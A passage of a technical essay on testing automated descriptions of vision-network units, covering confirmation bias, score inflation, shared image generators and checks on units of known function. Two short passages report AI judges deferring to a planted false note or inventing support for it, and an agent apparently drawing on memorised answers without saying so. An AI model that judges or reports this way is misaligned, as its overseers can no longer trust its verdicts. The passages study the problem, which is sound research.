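1 − *s* = 1 − *a*/*p* + *f* × (1 − *p*)/*p*

The left side is the chance that an image of the concept reveals a mistake, and *f* is the chance that an image without it does. If the description covers about as many images as the unit responds to, *a*/*p* is 1 and the first two terms on the right cancel. If *p* is 1%, an image of the concept is then 99 times as likely to reveal a mistake as a random image without it.

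The description "dog" for the pets unit violates this assumption. If 1% of images show dogs and another 1% show other pets, the unit responds to twice as many images as the description covers. The chance of finding a mistake is then zero with images of dogs and about one in 99 with random images without dogs. Descriptions written from a unit's strongest images tend to be too narrow, so the positive test strategy fails for many units.

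Klayman and Ha add that the right test also depends on which mistake is worse. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the applicants judged competent, while a doctor worried about a dangerous infection should look for missed cases among people who tested negative. A researcher who wants to change a model's behaviour by switching off a "dog" unit should likewise test images without dogs, because if the unit also responds to cats, switching it off will affect how the model handles them too.

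A small change to Wason's task made people much better at it. Tweney and colleagues (1980) labelled each triple "DAX" or "MED" instead of "yes" or "no". Participants tried even fewer triples that they expected to break their rule. But they now treated DAX and MED as two rules, and looking for examples of each made them more likely to find the boundary between them.

The same idea could work for units. A researcher could write one description of what activates the unit and another of what leaves it inactive, then generate images from both. For the pets unit, the second description might be "animals other than dogs". A generated cat would then activate the unit, showing that this description was wrong.

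### When the description writes the prompts

People doing Wason's task could have tried 2, 4, 7 by accident and learned that their rule was too narrow. A program that inserts "dog" into a prompt template never produces a prompt for a cat, so its test can't show whether the unit also responds to cats.

Letting a language model write more varied prompts does not necessarily help. A model that writes test prompts is choosing evidence while exploring a question, and *Failing to Falsify* (2026) examines confirmation bias in how models do this. Many other studies of confirmation bias in language models look at how a model judges a claim it is given.

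MAIA, the agent that SAIA builds on, has this problem. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024), in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, built it from GPT-4V. To describe a neuron, it works in a loop:

1. It usually begins with the 15 ImageNet photographs that activate the neuron most.
2. It writes several hypotheses about what they have in common.
3. It writes a short program that generates or edits images to test these hypotheses, and measures the neuron's activation on them.
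4. It revises the hypotheses and repeats the process until it is confident enough to give a description.

MAIA is much more flexible than a fixed template. It can test a bow tie on a pet and on a child, for example, or give a horse the horns of an antelope. But Rott Shaham and colleagues report that it needs human supervision to avoid confirmation bias and conclusions based on too few images. In one case, MAIA generated an underwater picture that activated a neuron more than any of the photographs had. It then stopped and gave an overly specific description based on that one picture.

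MAIA's instructions may be partly responsible. They are to test both general and specific hypotheses, but to update hypotheses only if the new activations are higher than in earlier experiments. Taken literally, this rules out learning from a failed prediction. If a picture of a dog should have activated the neuron and did not, the low activation is a reason to revise the description "dog", but MAIA would have to keep it.

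Newer versions still use this loop. In AnyBottle, Stammer and colleagues tell the agent to conclude after 25 rounds. The limit saves time, but a wrong description can go undetected for 25 rounds as easily as for five if every round tests only what the description predicts.

### When the score chooses the description

Many methods try several descriptions and keep the one with the highest score. This score will usually be too high, even if the researcher generates every image fairly, because picking the highest score favors descriptions that were lucky with their images.

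Suppose ten descriptions are equally good. The unit's mean activation is the same for all of them, and its activations on single images of each have a standard deviation of σ. A researcher generates five images per description and averages the activations. The standard deviation of such an average is

σ / √5 = 0.447σ

If the averages are roughly normally distributed, the highest of ten will be, on average, 1.54 of these standard deviations above the true mean. The winner's score is therefore too high by

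1.54 × 0.447σ = 0.69σ

or about 0.7 standard deviations of single-image activation. This comes entirely from picking the highest score, since no description is better than the others. The excess grows slowly with the number of candidates and shrinks with the number of images:

| Equally good candidates | Excess with 5 images each | Excess with 50 images each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.52σ | 0.16σ |
| 10 | 0.69σ | 0.22σ |
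| 20 | 0.84σ | 0.26σ |

Generating five new images of the winner removes the excess. Chance raised the winner's score on the first five images, but the new ones are independent of them, so their expected average is the true mean. The researcher should report only the score on the new images, because pooling all ten would still leave half of the excess.

Testing the chosen description on new images corrects its score but doesn't change which description was chosen. If one of the ten descriptions is better than the rest by 0.5σ, it wins about 38% of the time with five images each and about 96% of the time with fifty. Using five images per candidate to save time may therefore lead to worse descriptions.

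When Ji and colleagues discard SIEVE's low-scoring descriptions, the average score of the rest is too high for the same reason, unless they retest the remaining descriptions on new images.

### When the search and the test share a generator

A description can also score too high because the test images share a bias with the images used to find it. If a generator adds a sunset to nearly every image of a "steam train", that description will score well for a unit that responds to sunsets, both in the search and on fifty new images from the same generator.

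LINE searches for descriptions with SDXL, the same image generator that CoSy uses to test them. Zaigrajew and colleagues start each search by running 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes through the network. The seeds are the names of the five classes whose photographs activate the unit most, plus five random class names. LINE generates five images of each seed and scores the seed by the unit's average activation on those images.

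In each of the next ten rounds, a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the list of concepts and scores and proposes a new concept of one to three words. LINE scores the new concept the same way and adds it to the list. After the last round, the language model tries to summarise the top three concepts in a single phrase. LINE scores this phrase too, and returns the concept with the highest score.

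One search began with "pool table" (which scored 0.88), "dumbbell" (0.72) and "barbell" (0.62). In the third round, the language model proposed "weightlifting", which scored 1.46. The next seven proposals were "bar", "weighted axis", "iron", "heavy bar", "dumbbell", "barbell" and "weight bar". None scored above 0.72, and none involved pool tables, although "pool table" still had the second-highest score.

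Zaigrajew and colleagues acknowledge that the search narrowed to weightlifting and may have missed other things that activate the unit. The prompt encourages this by requiring each new concept from the language model to relate to the highest-scoring ones. Repeating "dumbbell" and "barbell" also provided no new evidence. LINE always uses the same random seeds for the same concept, so a repeated concept gets the same score, even if that score was high by chance.

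CoSy then tests the winning description on images from its own prompt template, so a high score due to chance in the five search images should not carry over. But LINE's search and CoSy both use SDXL by default. The table shows averages over 100 units in each of six combinations of network and training data. It includes two variants of LINE, one that uses FLUX.1-dev for the search and one that skips the ten rounds and takes the best seed. The correlation is between the unit's activation and SigLIP's score for the description on real photographs.

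| Method | AUC | MAD | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LINE with SDXL | 0.95 | 3.71 | 0.047 |
| LINE with FLUX | 0.93 | 3.41 | 0.046 |
| LINE, best seed only | 0.90 | 3.01 | 0.045 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.84 | 2.74 | 0.024 |
| INVERT | 0.82 | 1.81 | 0.024 |
| Describe-and-Dissect (Bai and colleagues) | 0.76 | 2.06 | 0.041 |

Zaigrajew and colleagues anticipate the objection that LINE does well because it shares a generator with the test, and they give two answers. The first is the version of LINE that uses FLUX. Its CoSy scores are lower but still higher on average than those of the other methods, and its correlation is about the same. They conclude that the choice of generator matters only if the evaluation uses the same one.

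By this comparison, sharing SDXL accounts for about 0.02 of LINE's 0.11 lead over CLIP-Dissect in AUC, and about 0.3 of its 0.97 lead in MAD. But on a ResNet-18 trained on Places365, LINE with FLUX has a MAD of 3.51, slightly below CLIP-Dissect's 3.63.

The swap removes only effects specific to SDXL. Images from FLUX and SDXL probably share many features, such as clean compositions and centered subjects. LINE searches for phrases whose generated images activate the unit, while CLIP-Dissect and INVERT work from photographs. LINE may therefore have an advantage in any test with generated images.

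Another part of the lead may come from the vocabulary. In the original CoSy benchmark, Kopf and colleagues added the ImageNet and Places365 class names to the other methods' word lists, which improved those methods' scores. Zaigrajew and colleagues removed these additions. INVERT still had the ImageNet class names that LINE starts from, but CLIP-Dissect had only its list of common English words.

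Their second answer is the correlation, which uses no generated images. LINE ranks first or second on every network and first overall. Its correlation is about twice that of CLIP-Dissect and INVERT, which is good evidence that its descriptions are better than theirs for reasons other than the shared generator.

The comparison with Describe-and-Dissect is less convincing. Zaigrajew and colleagues found a bug in its code that affected its results on the two vision transformers. On the other four networks, the two methods describe the units about equally well by the test on photographs, with an average correlation of 0.056 for LINE and 0.058 for Describe-and-Dissect. LINE is far ahead by the test on generated images, with an average AUC of 0.95 compared with 0.83.

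The ten rounds of search show a similar gap, raising the AUC from 0.90 to 0.95 but the correlation only from 0.045 to 0.047. On three of the six networks, the best seed has a higher correlation than the final description. Only about a quarter of the final descriptions come from the language model, but that should limit the gain in both measures, not just the correlation. Zaigrajew and colleagues explain that they designed LINE's score to align with CoSy, whose scores are only weakly related to the correlation. They suggest that future versions might do better in practice with a different target.

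### How to read the small correlations

The original table gives the correlations in units of 0.1, so LINE's printed value of 0.47 means 0.047. Rare concepts have low correlations even when the description is right, so a value this close to zero doesn't by itself show that a description is wrong.

Suppose a concept raises both the unit's activation and SigLIP's score by five standard deviations, and the two are otherwise unrelated. With *p* again the share of photographs that show the concept, the correlation is

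25 × *p* × (1 − *p*) / (1 + 25 × *p* × (1 − *p*))

This value is 0.69 if a tenth of the photographs show the concept, and 0.024 if one in 1,000 does, as for a single ImageNet class. The description is equally good in both cases, but in the second nearly all the variation comes from photographs without the concept.

A correlation of 0.047 is therefore not strong evidence that LINE's descriptions are poor. Comparing methods on the same units, as the table does, is safer, though a method that tends to produce broader descriptions may still have an advantage.

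### Scoring rivals on a shared pool of images

Researchers can avoid basing a description's test on the description itself by using images meant for competing descriptions. Rott Shaham and colleagues do this when they evaluate MAIA, comparing its description of a neuron with one from MILAN and one from a human expert who had the same tools as MAIA.

1. For each description, GPT-4 writes seven prompts for images that should activate the neuron strongly, and seven for unrelated "neutral" images, such as a red bus or a field of flowers. This gives 14 prompts per description and 42 in total.
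2. The 42 prompts go into one pool. For each description, a separate copy of GPT-4 selects the seven prompts that fit it best and the seven that fit it least. These can come from any of the three descriptions.
3. DALL-E 3 generates the images, and the neuron's average activation on each set of seven is recorded as the description's positive and neutral score.

The pool can reveal that a description is incomplete. Suppose a neuron responds to trains and dogs, but one method describes it only as "trains". If another method's description mentions dogs, the pool will include pictures of dogs. GPT-4 may select some of them as neutral images for "trains", and the neuron will then be unexpectedly active on the neutral set.

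The table shows the average activation on positive images, then on neutral images. The human descriptions cover only a quarter of the neurons. For DINO, some of the printed averages for MAIA and the human experts don't match the results for the separate layers, so the table gives averages recalculated from the layer results.

| Network | MILAN | MAIA | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-152 | 2.99 / 1.42 | 3.50 / 1.33 | 4.15 / 1.34 |
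| DINO (vision transformer) | 1.03 / −0.32 | 1.93 / −0.22 | 2.75 / −0.55 |
| CLIP's ResNet-50 | 2.79 / 1.74 | 3.41 / 1.75 | 3.29 / 1.89 |

On average, MAIA beats MILAN on all three networks and the human experts on one, but the results differ greatly between layers. In the last block of ResNet-152, MAIA's positive images have an average activation of 7.10 and its neutral images 1.74. In the first block, the averages are 0.78 and 0.69, so the descriptions barely predict activation. The human experts' positive images activated the neurons in that block less than their neutral images did (0.46 and 0.64).

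The test's main limit, which Rott Shaham and colleagues point out, is that it is informative only if at least one method produces relevant prompts. If all three descriptions miss the dogs, the pool will probably contain no dogs.

Even when the missing images are in the pool, GPT-4 may not select them. For "trains", a dog is about as unrelated as a red bus or a field of flowers, so it has a reasonable chance of being chosen. For "dog", a cat is a closer match than a bus, and with 21 neutral prompts in the pool for only seven places, the cats may never be used. The method is therefore better at finding missed causes that are unrelated to the description than ones that are closely related to it.

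The pool can also help a description that is too broad. If a unit responds only to dogs, and one method labels it "animal" while another labels it "dog", GPT-4 may pick the second method's dog prompts as good examples of an animal. The broad description then scores well because of the other method's prompts. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) make a related criticism of this kind of evaluation in *Automated Interpretability*, a set of university course notes, where they write that many of the best-scoring explanations are extremely vague.

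Scoring every description on the whole pool would avoid both problems. A language model would predict from each description which of the 42 images activate the unit, and the researcher would compare the predictions with the real activations. "Dog" would lose points for every cat image that activates the unit, and "animal" would lose points for every bear image that does not.

### Stating predictions beforehand

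A researcher who decides what the results mean only after seeing them can find support for almost any description. In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warn that inspecting images by eye can work like a Rorschach test, in which people see what they already believe. Inspection by eye also lets researchers pick the most convincing examples, even unintentionally.

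Saliency maps are a warning about confirmation bias. These heat maps are supposed to show which parts of an image mattered to a network's decision. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues replaced the trained weights of networks with random ones and found that many saliency methods still produced nearly the same maps. Some of the maps also looked much like the output of a simple edge detector, which doesn't use the network at all. The maps had seemed convincing because people find edges meaningful too.

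Leavitt and Morcos recommend stating a falsifiable hypothesis and show how to strengthen one in four steps. Their example is about whether networks depend on neurons that respond to particular features. The table applies the same steps to the description "dog".

| Strength | What Leavitt and Morcos change | A version for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Very weak | Nothing could prove it wrong | The unit has something to do with dogs |
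| Weak | It predicts that something exists | Some pictures of dogs will activate the unit |
| Average | It predicts the result of an intervention | Replacing the dog in a photograph will lower the activation |
| Strong | It predicts sizes, and a rival hypothesis predicts something else | Hairless dogs will activate the unit at least half as much as other dogs, and fur coats will not activate it. If the unit responds to fur, the reverse will happen |

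CoSy's test falls between weak and average on this scale. It has a numerical score and a baseline, but no rival hypothesis and no specified score that would count against the description.

A useful prediction should give the number of images, the controls, the threshold for a pass and the rule for discarding faulty images. Even if all this is written down beforehand, a wrong description can pass easily. For example, "the AUC against random photographs will be above 0.8" is a clear prediction, but the description "dog" would satisfy it for a unit that responds to pets or fur.

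The number of attempts also matters. An agent that revises its description and retests it after a failure, as SAIA does in its reflection rounds, has several chances to pass. If a wrong description passes 10% of the time by luck, the chance that at least one of four such descriptions passes is 34%. The researcher should report every attempt or test the final description on new images.

*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) finds that causal research, which changes something inside a network and measures the effect, comes closer to Leavitt and Morcos's standard than earlier work did, but that most of the hypotheses in this research are still only weakly to moderately falsifiable. According to the paper, a claim needs a stable unit, predictable effects and clear criteria for failure if it is to guide repairs to a model.

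### Keeping prompt writers and checkers blind

MAIA can ask a new copy of GPT-4V to describe a set of images without showing it the hypotheses or earlier experiments, much as medical trials often hide from doctors which patients received the drug. This reduces the risk that an image will be described as showing a dog because the hypothesis predicts one. But MAIA still chooses which images to generate. If it generates only dogs, the experiment can't show whether the unit also responds to cats, even if every description is accurate.

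*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) shows that prior information can easily sway language models that judge other AI agents' work, even when they can use tools to verify the results. Adding one false note from a supposed authority overturned up to 40% of a judge's correct verdicts, although the judge had collected decisive evidence. Some judges reached the right conclusion and then deferred to the note, some invented support for it, and others stopped checking at the first sign that the note was right. Simple countermeasures reduced the effect but never removed it.

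These judges were not looking at generated images, so the 40% may not apply to such images. Still, it seems wise to withhold information that a checker does not need. For example, a prompt asking a model whether a picture contains a dog has to mention the dog, but it can leave out that "dog" is the hypothesis and how strongly the picture activated the unit.

Blinding the prompt writer is harder. One option is to reuse prompts written for other units, since the description under test did not influence them. Another is to have a language model write prompts from a list of ordinary objects and scenes. Neither is likely to produce good near-misses, such as a hairless dog or a fur coat on a hanger, because writing those requires knowing the description. A sensible test therefore uses both blind prompts and prompts written with knowledge of the description, and reports the results separately.

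### New images and a second generator

Generating the test images from new random seeds keeps chance results in the search from carrying over to the test, but the images still share the generator's biases. Using a second generator for the test removes some of these biases, for example by searching with SDXL and testing with FLUX.

MAIA's results suggest that this matters beyond LINE. MAIA normally uses Stable Diffusion 1.5 for its experiments, while the evaluation uses DALL-E 3. When Rott Shaham and colleagues switched MAIA's experiments to DALL-E 3 too, its average score on positive images rose from 3.56 to 4.64 for ResNet-152 and from 3.62 to 4.34 for CLIP's ResNet-50, but fell slightly for DINO, from 1.98 to 1.88. They attribute the overall improvement to the better generator, which is plausible because Stable Diffusion 1.5 sometimes failed to follow MAIA's instructions. But using the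 same generator for the search and the test may also have raised the scores. Testing both versions with a third generator would help separate the two explanations.

Two generators can still have the same bias. If both put nearly every dog on a lawn, their agreement is weak evidence that the unit responds to dogs rather than grass. The second generator may also be worse at drawing the concept, so a lower score on its images does not necessarily mean that the score on the first generator's images was too high.

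Real photographs avoid the generators' biases, but they provide an independent test only if the search has not already used them. LINE chooses its seeds from the ImageNet validation photographs, and for networks trained on ImageNet, the correlation check uses the same photographs. Using half of them for the search and the other half for the test would remove this overlap with almost no extra effort, though both halves would still share the collection's biases.

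## Checking the tests on units whose function is known

Nobody knows the right description of a hidden unit in advance, so it is hard to tell whether a high score comes from a good description or a lenient test. If "dog" gets an AUC of 0.95, the unit may respond to dogs, or the test may be so easy that "cat" and "lawn" would also have scored 0.95. Researchers can check the test on units whose function they already know by seeing whether the right description scores higher than wrong ones.

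Units whose function is known include a classifier's outputs, which are trained to predict named classes, and artificial units programmed to follow a rule. With both kinds, the result of the check depends heavily on which wrong descriptions the researchers include.

### True and random class names

An output unit's class name can serve as its known description. Kopf and colleagues ran CoSy on 50 output units from each of four ImageNet classifiers, once with each unit's own class name and once with a random one.

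| Classifier | AUC, true name | AUC, random name | MAD, true name | MAD, random name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.98 | 0.47 | 6.46 | −0.11 |
| DenseNet161 | 0.99 | 0.44 | 7.11 | −0.19 |
| GoogLeNet | 0.99 | 0.48 | 7.74 | −0.06 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.99 | 0.49 | 13.12 | 0.09 |

The gap between the scores for true and random names is large, and the check covers the whole procedure from prompt to score. If the generator had produced unusable images, or most units had responded to any generated image, the two kinds of names would have scored about the same.

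For ResNet-18, though, at least one of the 50 correct names must have had an AUC below 0.7. Their AUCs have a mean of 0.98 and a standard deviation of 0.09, and because an AUC can't exceed 1, the spread couldn't be that wide otherwise. The cause may be an ambiguous name. For example, ImageNet has two classes called "crane", one for the bird and one for the machine.

The check's main weakness is that random names are easy to reject. For a pug unit, the random class will usually be something like a submarine or a tennis ball. It will be another dog only about one time in nine, and most classes have far fewer close relatives than pugs do.

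The comparison by Kopf and colleagues shows that CoSy rejects unrelated descriptions, but it provides almost no evidence about whether CoSy rejects descriptions that are wrong but close. A much cruder test could do better on the same comparison. Suppose a test gives a score of 1 to any description from the same broad category as the unit, and 0 to all others. If each category holds 50 of the 1,000 classes, true names average 1 and random names average 0.05. That gap is wider than CoSy's, even though the test gives "pug" and "bulldog" the same score.

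### Ranking correct descriptions above incorrect ones

Oikarinen and colleagues ran a more demanding check on the scores. They paired every unit whose function is known with every description in a list, scored all the pairs, and sorted them from highest to lowest. With 1,000 units and 1,000 class names, there are a million pairs, of which only 1,000 are correct.

They summarise the ranking as the area under the precision-recall curve, which they call the meta-AUPRC. To calculate it, they go down the list, note at each correct pair what share of the pairs so far are correct, and average these shares. The meta-AUPRC is 1 if every correct pair ranks above every incorrect one, and about 0.001 for a random order of the million pairs.

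They repeated this in ten settings. These included output units of image classifiers and of two GPT-2 language models, and units trained to detect attributes of birds, such as wing colour. In each setting they used 5% of the units to choose details such as the activation threshold, and the rest for the results. The averages for some of the scores were:

| Score | Average meta-AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.88 |
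| Cosine similarity | 0.87 |
| F1 or IoU | 0.81 |
| AUC (labels of active and inactive images) | 0.77 |
| Inverse AUC (the AUC in CoSy) | 0.76 |
| MAD | 0.70 |
| Necessity alone | 0.67 |
| Correlation, top-and-random | 0.66 |

The scores that passed the missing-labels and extra-labels tests mostly rank highest here too. But these averages mix easy and hard settings, and the difference between the two is clearer in the two versions of the ImageNet check. One used only the 1,000 classes. The other added 400 units that stand for broader categories, along with the names of those categories, so the list of wrong descriptions for a pug unit included "dog".

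| Score | Classes only | Classes and broader categories |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 1.00 | 0.94 |
| F1 or IoU | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| Inverse AUC (the AUC in CoSy) | 0.94 | 0.81 |
| MAD | 1.00 | 0.19 |
| Necessity alone | 1.00 | 0.08 |

When the candidate descriptions are only class names, even the necessity test alone looks almost perfect. Adding broader categories reveals this test's weakness. Every image that activates a pug unit also shows a dog, a mammal and an animal, so all these descriptions get the top score.

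The MAD has the opposite problem. Domestic cats make up five of the 1,000 classes, and a perfect unit for them might have an activation of 1 for cats and 0 otherwise. In the version of the MAD that Oikarinen and colleagues use, "cat" would score 1 for this unit. "Persian cat" would score 1 − 4/999, or 0.996, because the other four kinds of cat are only 4 of the 999 control classes. If a less reliable unit averages 0.8 on its own class, its correct name scores about 0.8. That is lower than the cat unit's score for any single kind of cat, even though all five of those names are wrong.

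This example also shows that the meta-AUPRC can be a stricter test than a researcher may need. "Cat" still scores slightly higher than "Persian cat" for the cat unit. The ranking is worse because it pools all units, so it also penalises a score whose scale varies between units. That variation doesn't matter to someone who only wants to choose between two descriptions of the same unit. CoSy divides the MAD by the standard deviation of the controls, which changes how units compare, so the 0.19 may not apply to CoSy's version.

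Imperfect labels make near misses even harder to detect. When Oikarinen and colleagues replaced ImageNet's own labels with SigLIP's predictions in the version with broader categories, correlation fell from 0.94 to 0.70 and CoSy's AUC fell from 0.81 to 0.54.

### Real categories instead of random labels

A real near miss is a meaningful category, not a random set of labels. The table therefore compares the missing-labels and extra-labels tests with the versions that Oikarinen and colleagues ran on WordNet categories. It shows how often the score correctly fell for output units of ViT-B/16.

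| Score | Random half of the labels | Real subcategory | Twice as many labels | Real broader category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| F1 | 97% | 92% | 100% | 100% |
| Inverse AUC (the AUC in CoSy) | 52% | 54% | 100% | 96% |
| MAD | 58% | 52% | 100% | 100% |
| AUC (labels of active and inactive images) | 99% | 97% | 17% | 52% |

They call the results essentially identical. That is fair for passing and failing, since no score crosses the 90% line. But some figures change a lot, such as the rise from 17% to 52% in the last row. A likely reason is that the random version always doubles the number of labels, whereas a real category can be many times larger than the class inside it, and bigger mistakes are easier to detect.

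Both of these checks use labelled photographs instead of the generator, so they test the formula for the score but cannot show that the prompt "animal" produces mostly dogs. CoSy's comparison with random names does include the generator, but almost none of those names are close to the correct one. A subcategory or broader category always overlaps with the correct concept in a simple way, because one contains the other. None of these checks deliberately includes a description of something that often appears in the same picture as the correct concept, such as "lawn" for a dog unit.

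### Artificial units with a built-in rule

Rott Shaham and colleagues built 85 units with more complicated known functions to evaluate MAIA. Each unit consists of two existing models and a rule. Grounded DINO draws a box around anything in the image that matches a text, such as "dog", and SAM traces the outline of the object in the box. The unit's activation is Grounded DINO's confidence that the concept is present, and the outline serves as the heat map that shows where a real unit is active.

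The units come in three kinds:

- Single-concept units respond to one thing, such as stripes or dogs.
- Either-or units respond if at least one of two things is present, such as a dog or a horse. If both are, the activation is the mean of the two confidences.
- Conditional units respond to one thing only if another is also there, such as a dog with a leash.

The concepts come from descriptions of real units that people wrote for MILAN's training data. MAIA had the same access to the artificial units as to real ones.

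These units are useful for checking a test because the same incomplete description fails in a different way on each kind. Suppose 100 of 10,000 photographs show dogs, another 100 show horses, and 20 of the dogs have a leash. If the artificial units follow their rules perfectly, the description "dog" has these rates:

| Unit responds to | Sufficiency | Necessity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 1 | 1 | 1 |
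| Dog or horse | 1 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Dog with a leash | 0.20 | 1 | 1 |

A unit that responds to a single concept provides a basic check on the tests of all three claims. If the unit responds only to dogs, a test that gives the description "dog" a low score is faulty. Single-concept units can also expose poor controls. For example, a poorly controlled test may give "dog" a high score on a unit that responds only to grass.

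An either-or unit lowers the necessity score. If the controls are horses, it also lowers the specificity score, from 0.99 to 0.

A conditional unit, such as one that responds to a dog only when it has a leash, should score low on sufficiency for "dog" because most dogs don't activate it. Whether the test shows this depends on the generator. If the generator puts a leash on 80% of its dogs, the measured sufficiency will be 0.80 instead of 0.20, and "dog" will look like a reasonable description.

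Rott Shaham and colleagues used their units differently, to compare ways of writing descriptions. For each comparison, ten people read the unit's true label and two descriptions, and each chose the description that matched the label better. They preferred MAIA's description to MILAN's 73% of the time, a human expert's to MILAN's 83% of the time, and MAIA's to a human expert's 53% of the time.

The last result is best read as a tie. The experts described only a quarter of the units, so there are roughly 210 judgments if each judge saw each pair once. The standard error is then at least 3 percentage points, although the paper reports much narrower intervals.

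The judges also only had to pick the description closer to the true label, so a description could win without being right. In the paper's example, the true label is "tail" and the choices are "fluffy and textured animal tails" and "circular objects and animals". The first is clearly better, but it is too narrow, since a smooth tail should activate the unit too.

Rott Shaham and colleagues also ran their predictive evaluation, which uses a shared pool of generated images, on the artificial units. MAIA again beat MILAN and did about as well as the experts. The test results therefore match the judges' verdict on which method is better on average. This is encouraging but indirect evidence for the test, and it doesn't show that the test picks the right description for any particular unit.

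### Why known units may be too easy

Training pushes each output unit to respond only to its label, so a short phrase describes it well. Many hidden units have no such phrase. Oikarinen and colleagues warn that hidden units may differ systematically from output units, and that readers therefore should not rely too heavily on their ranking of the scores. They are more confident about the missing-labels and extra-labels tests, which they also ran on hidden units and supported with a mathematical argument.

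Even a trained unit may not detect the attribute it was trained on. In one of the ten settings, Oikarinen and colleagues trained simple detectors for 112 bird attributes on top of CLIP. The best score reached a meta-AUPRC of only 0.47, compared with 0.90 for units in a network built to recognise the same attributes. The detectors were right about 90% of the time, but some attributes appear in only about 5% of the photographs, and for those a detector that always output "no" would be right 95% of the time. If a detector for a certain wing colour does not detect that colour, its official description is wrong and should get a low score.

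Artificial units follow their rules more closely, but they are cleaner than real ones. Rott Shaham and colleagues kept only concepts that Grounded DINO and SAM could find reliably. They note that such units can't imitate neurons that detect edges or the wheel-and-spoke pattern shared by flowers and bicycle tyres. A confidence threshold also removes weak matches, so these units lack the long tail of weak responses that makes real units hard to describe.

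The rule for either-or units also means that adding something the unit responds to can lower its activation. If Grounded DINO is 80% confident about a dog and 40% confident about a horse, the activation is 0.6 with both animals in the picture and 0.8 with the dog alone. A researcher who edited out the horse would see the activation rise and might conclude that horses suppress the unit.

### When the known answer is wrong or memorised

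For some components of real networks, the "known" function comes from earlier research. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash and colleagues, 2026) examines what can go wrong when such findings are used as the correct answers, in language models rather than vision models. An agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 had to explain what individual components do in six tasks, such as completing a sentence with the right name. The components were MLPs (small networks inside each layer) and attention heads, which carry information from one word to another. The models ranged from the small GPT-2 and Pythia to LLaMA-7B. GPT-5 then compared the agent's explanations with experts' published ones.

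The agent seemed to do fairly well, but some of its apparent mistakes were errors in the expert descriptions it was graded against. Experts had described one attention head in Pythia as attending to the previous token (a word or part of one). When Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, that token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent that correctly reported this would have lost points for contradicting the experts' description.

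Some of the apparent successes were also doubtful. When asked, Claude could list the components behind one of the tasks, with their positions and functions, without running any experiments. GPT-5 also showed signs of having memorised them. Claude never mentioned during the analysis that it recognised the task, and its answers contained errors, so an imperfect result does not rule out memorisation. For other tasks, Claude could guess a plausible answer from the prompts.

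To test whether the agent relied on memory or evidence, the team mixed the results of its experiments with scrambled ones. Accuracy hardly changed until more than 70% of the results were scrambled, then fell sharply, so the agent was using its experiments at least to some extent. Below 70%, it may have been relying on memory, or it may have been able to detect the pattern despite the noise.

The same thing could easily happen with vision units. The order of the ImageNet classes is public, and output unit 504 stands for "coffee mug" in the standard classifiers. MAIA's code refers to each unit by its number, layer and model, so an agent with this kind of access could name an output unit without looking at any images. Anyone who checks an agent on output units should hide the numbers. They can also shuffle the activations between images. If the agent still gives the right class, it did not get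 the answer from the experiment.

Haklay and colleagues also tried a check that needs no known answers. They swapped the weights of two attention heads that supposedly do the same job and measured how much the model's output changed. Expert groupings did better than random ones on all five tasks they tested. The check can show that two components have the same function, but not that a description of that function is correct.

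### Four descriptions for each unit

A more complete check would give each known unit four descriptions: the correct one, a narrower one, a broader one and one that names a correlated cue. The table has examples for three of the rules Rott Shaham and colleagues used.

| Unit responds to | Correct | Narrower | Broader | Correlated cue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | "grass" | "a lawn" | "plants" | "a horse" |
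| Dog or horse | "a dog or a horse" | "a dog" | "an animal" | "a cowboy" |
| Dog with a leash | "a dog on a leash" | "a pug on a leash" | "a dog" | "a dog walker" |

Pictures of the cue must usually contain what activates the unit. "A horse" is a good cue for a grass unit because horses often stand on grass. "Grass" would be a poor cue for a horse unit because most pictures of grass contain no horse, so any test would reject it.

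The researcher then runs the complete test on all four descriptions, with the same generator, number of images and controls. The unit counts as a success only if the correct description scores highest, by more than changing the random seed could account for, so a tie counts as a failure.

CoSy's AUC would probably fail this check. Take a perfect grass unit and 10,000 photographs, 1,000 of which show grass. Of these, 400 show lawns. Another 1,500 photographs show other plants, and there are 100 horses, 90 of them on grass. If the generated images have the same proportions as the photographs, the scores are:

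| Description | Sufficiency | Necessity | F1 | AUC against all photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "grass" | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| "a lawn" | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.95 |
| "plants" | 0.40 | 1 | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| "a horse" | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.90 |
| "a submarine" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The AUC looks excellent when "grass" is compared with "a submarine", much as it did in the comparison with random class names. But "a lawn" has the same AUC as "grass", and "a horse" is only 0.05 lower. That gap also disappears if the generator puts every horse on grass. F1 is clearly higher for "grass" than for all the others, provided that necessity is measured on photographs that activate the unit.

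The labels for those photographs should come from people, or at least from a model other than Grounded DINO. If Grounded DINO misses brown grass, for instance, the artificial unit will stay inactive on it, and labels from the same model would hide the mistake.

The rate at which each wrong description ties with or beats the correct one is worth reporting separately, because each points to a different fault. If the narrower description ties or wins, the test gives too little weight to necessity. If the broader one does, the generated images are probably too uniform, for example because "plants" produces mostly grass. If a correlated cue does, that suggests the test needs near-miss images, such as a horse in a stable and a meadow without horses.
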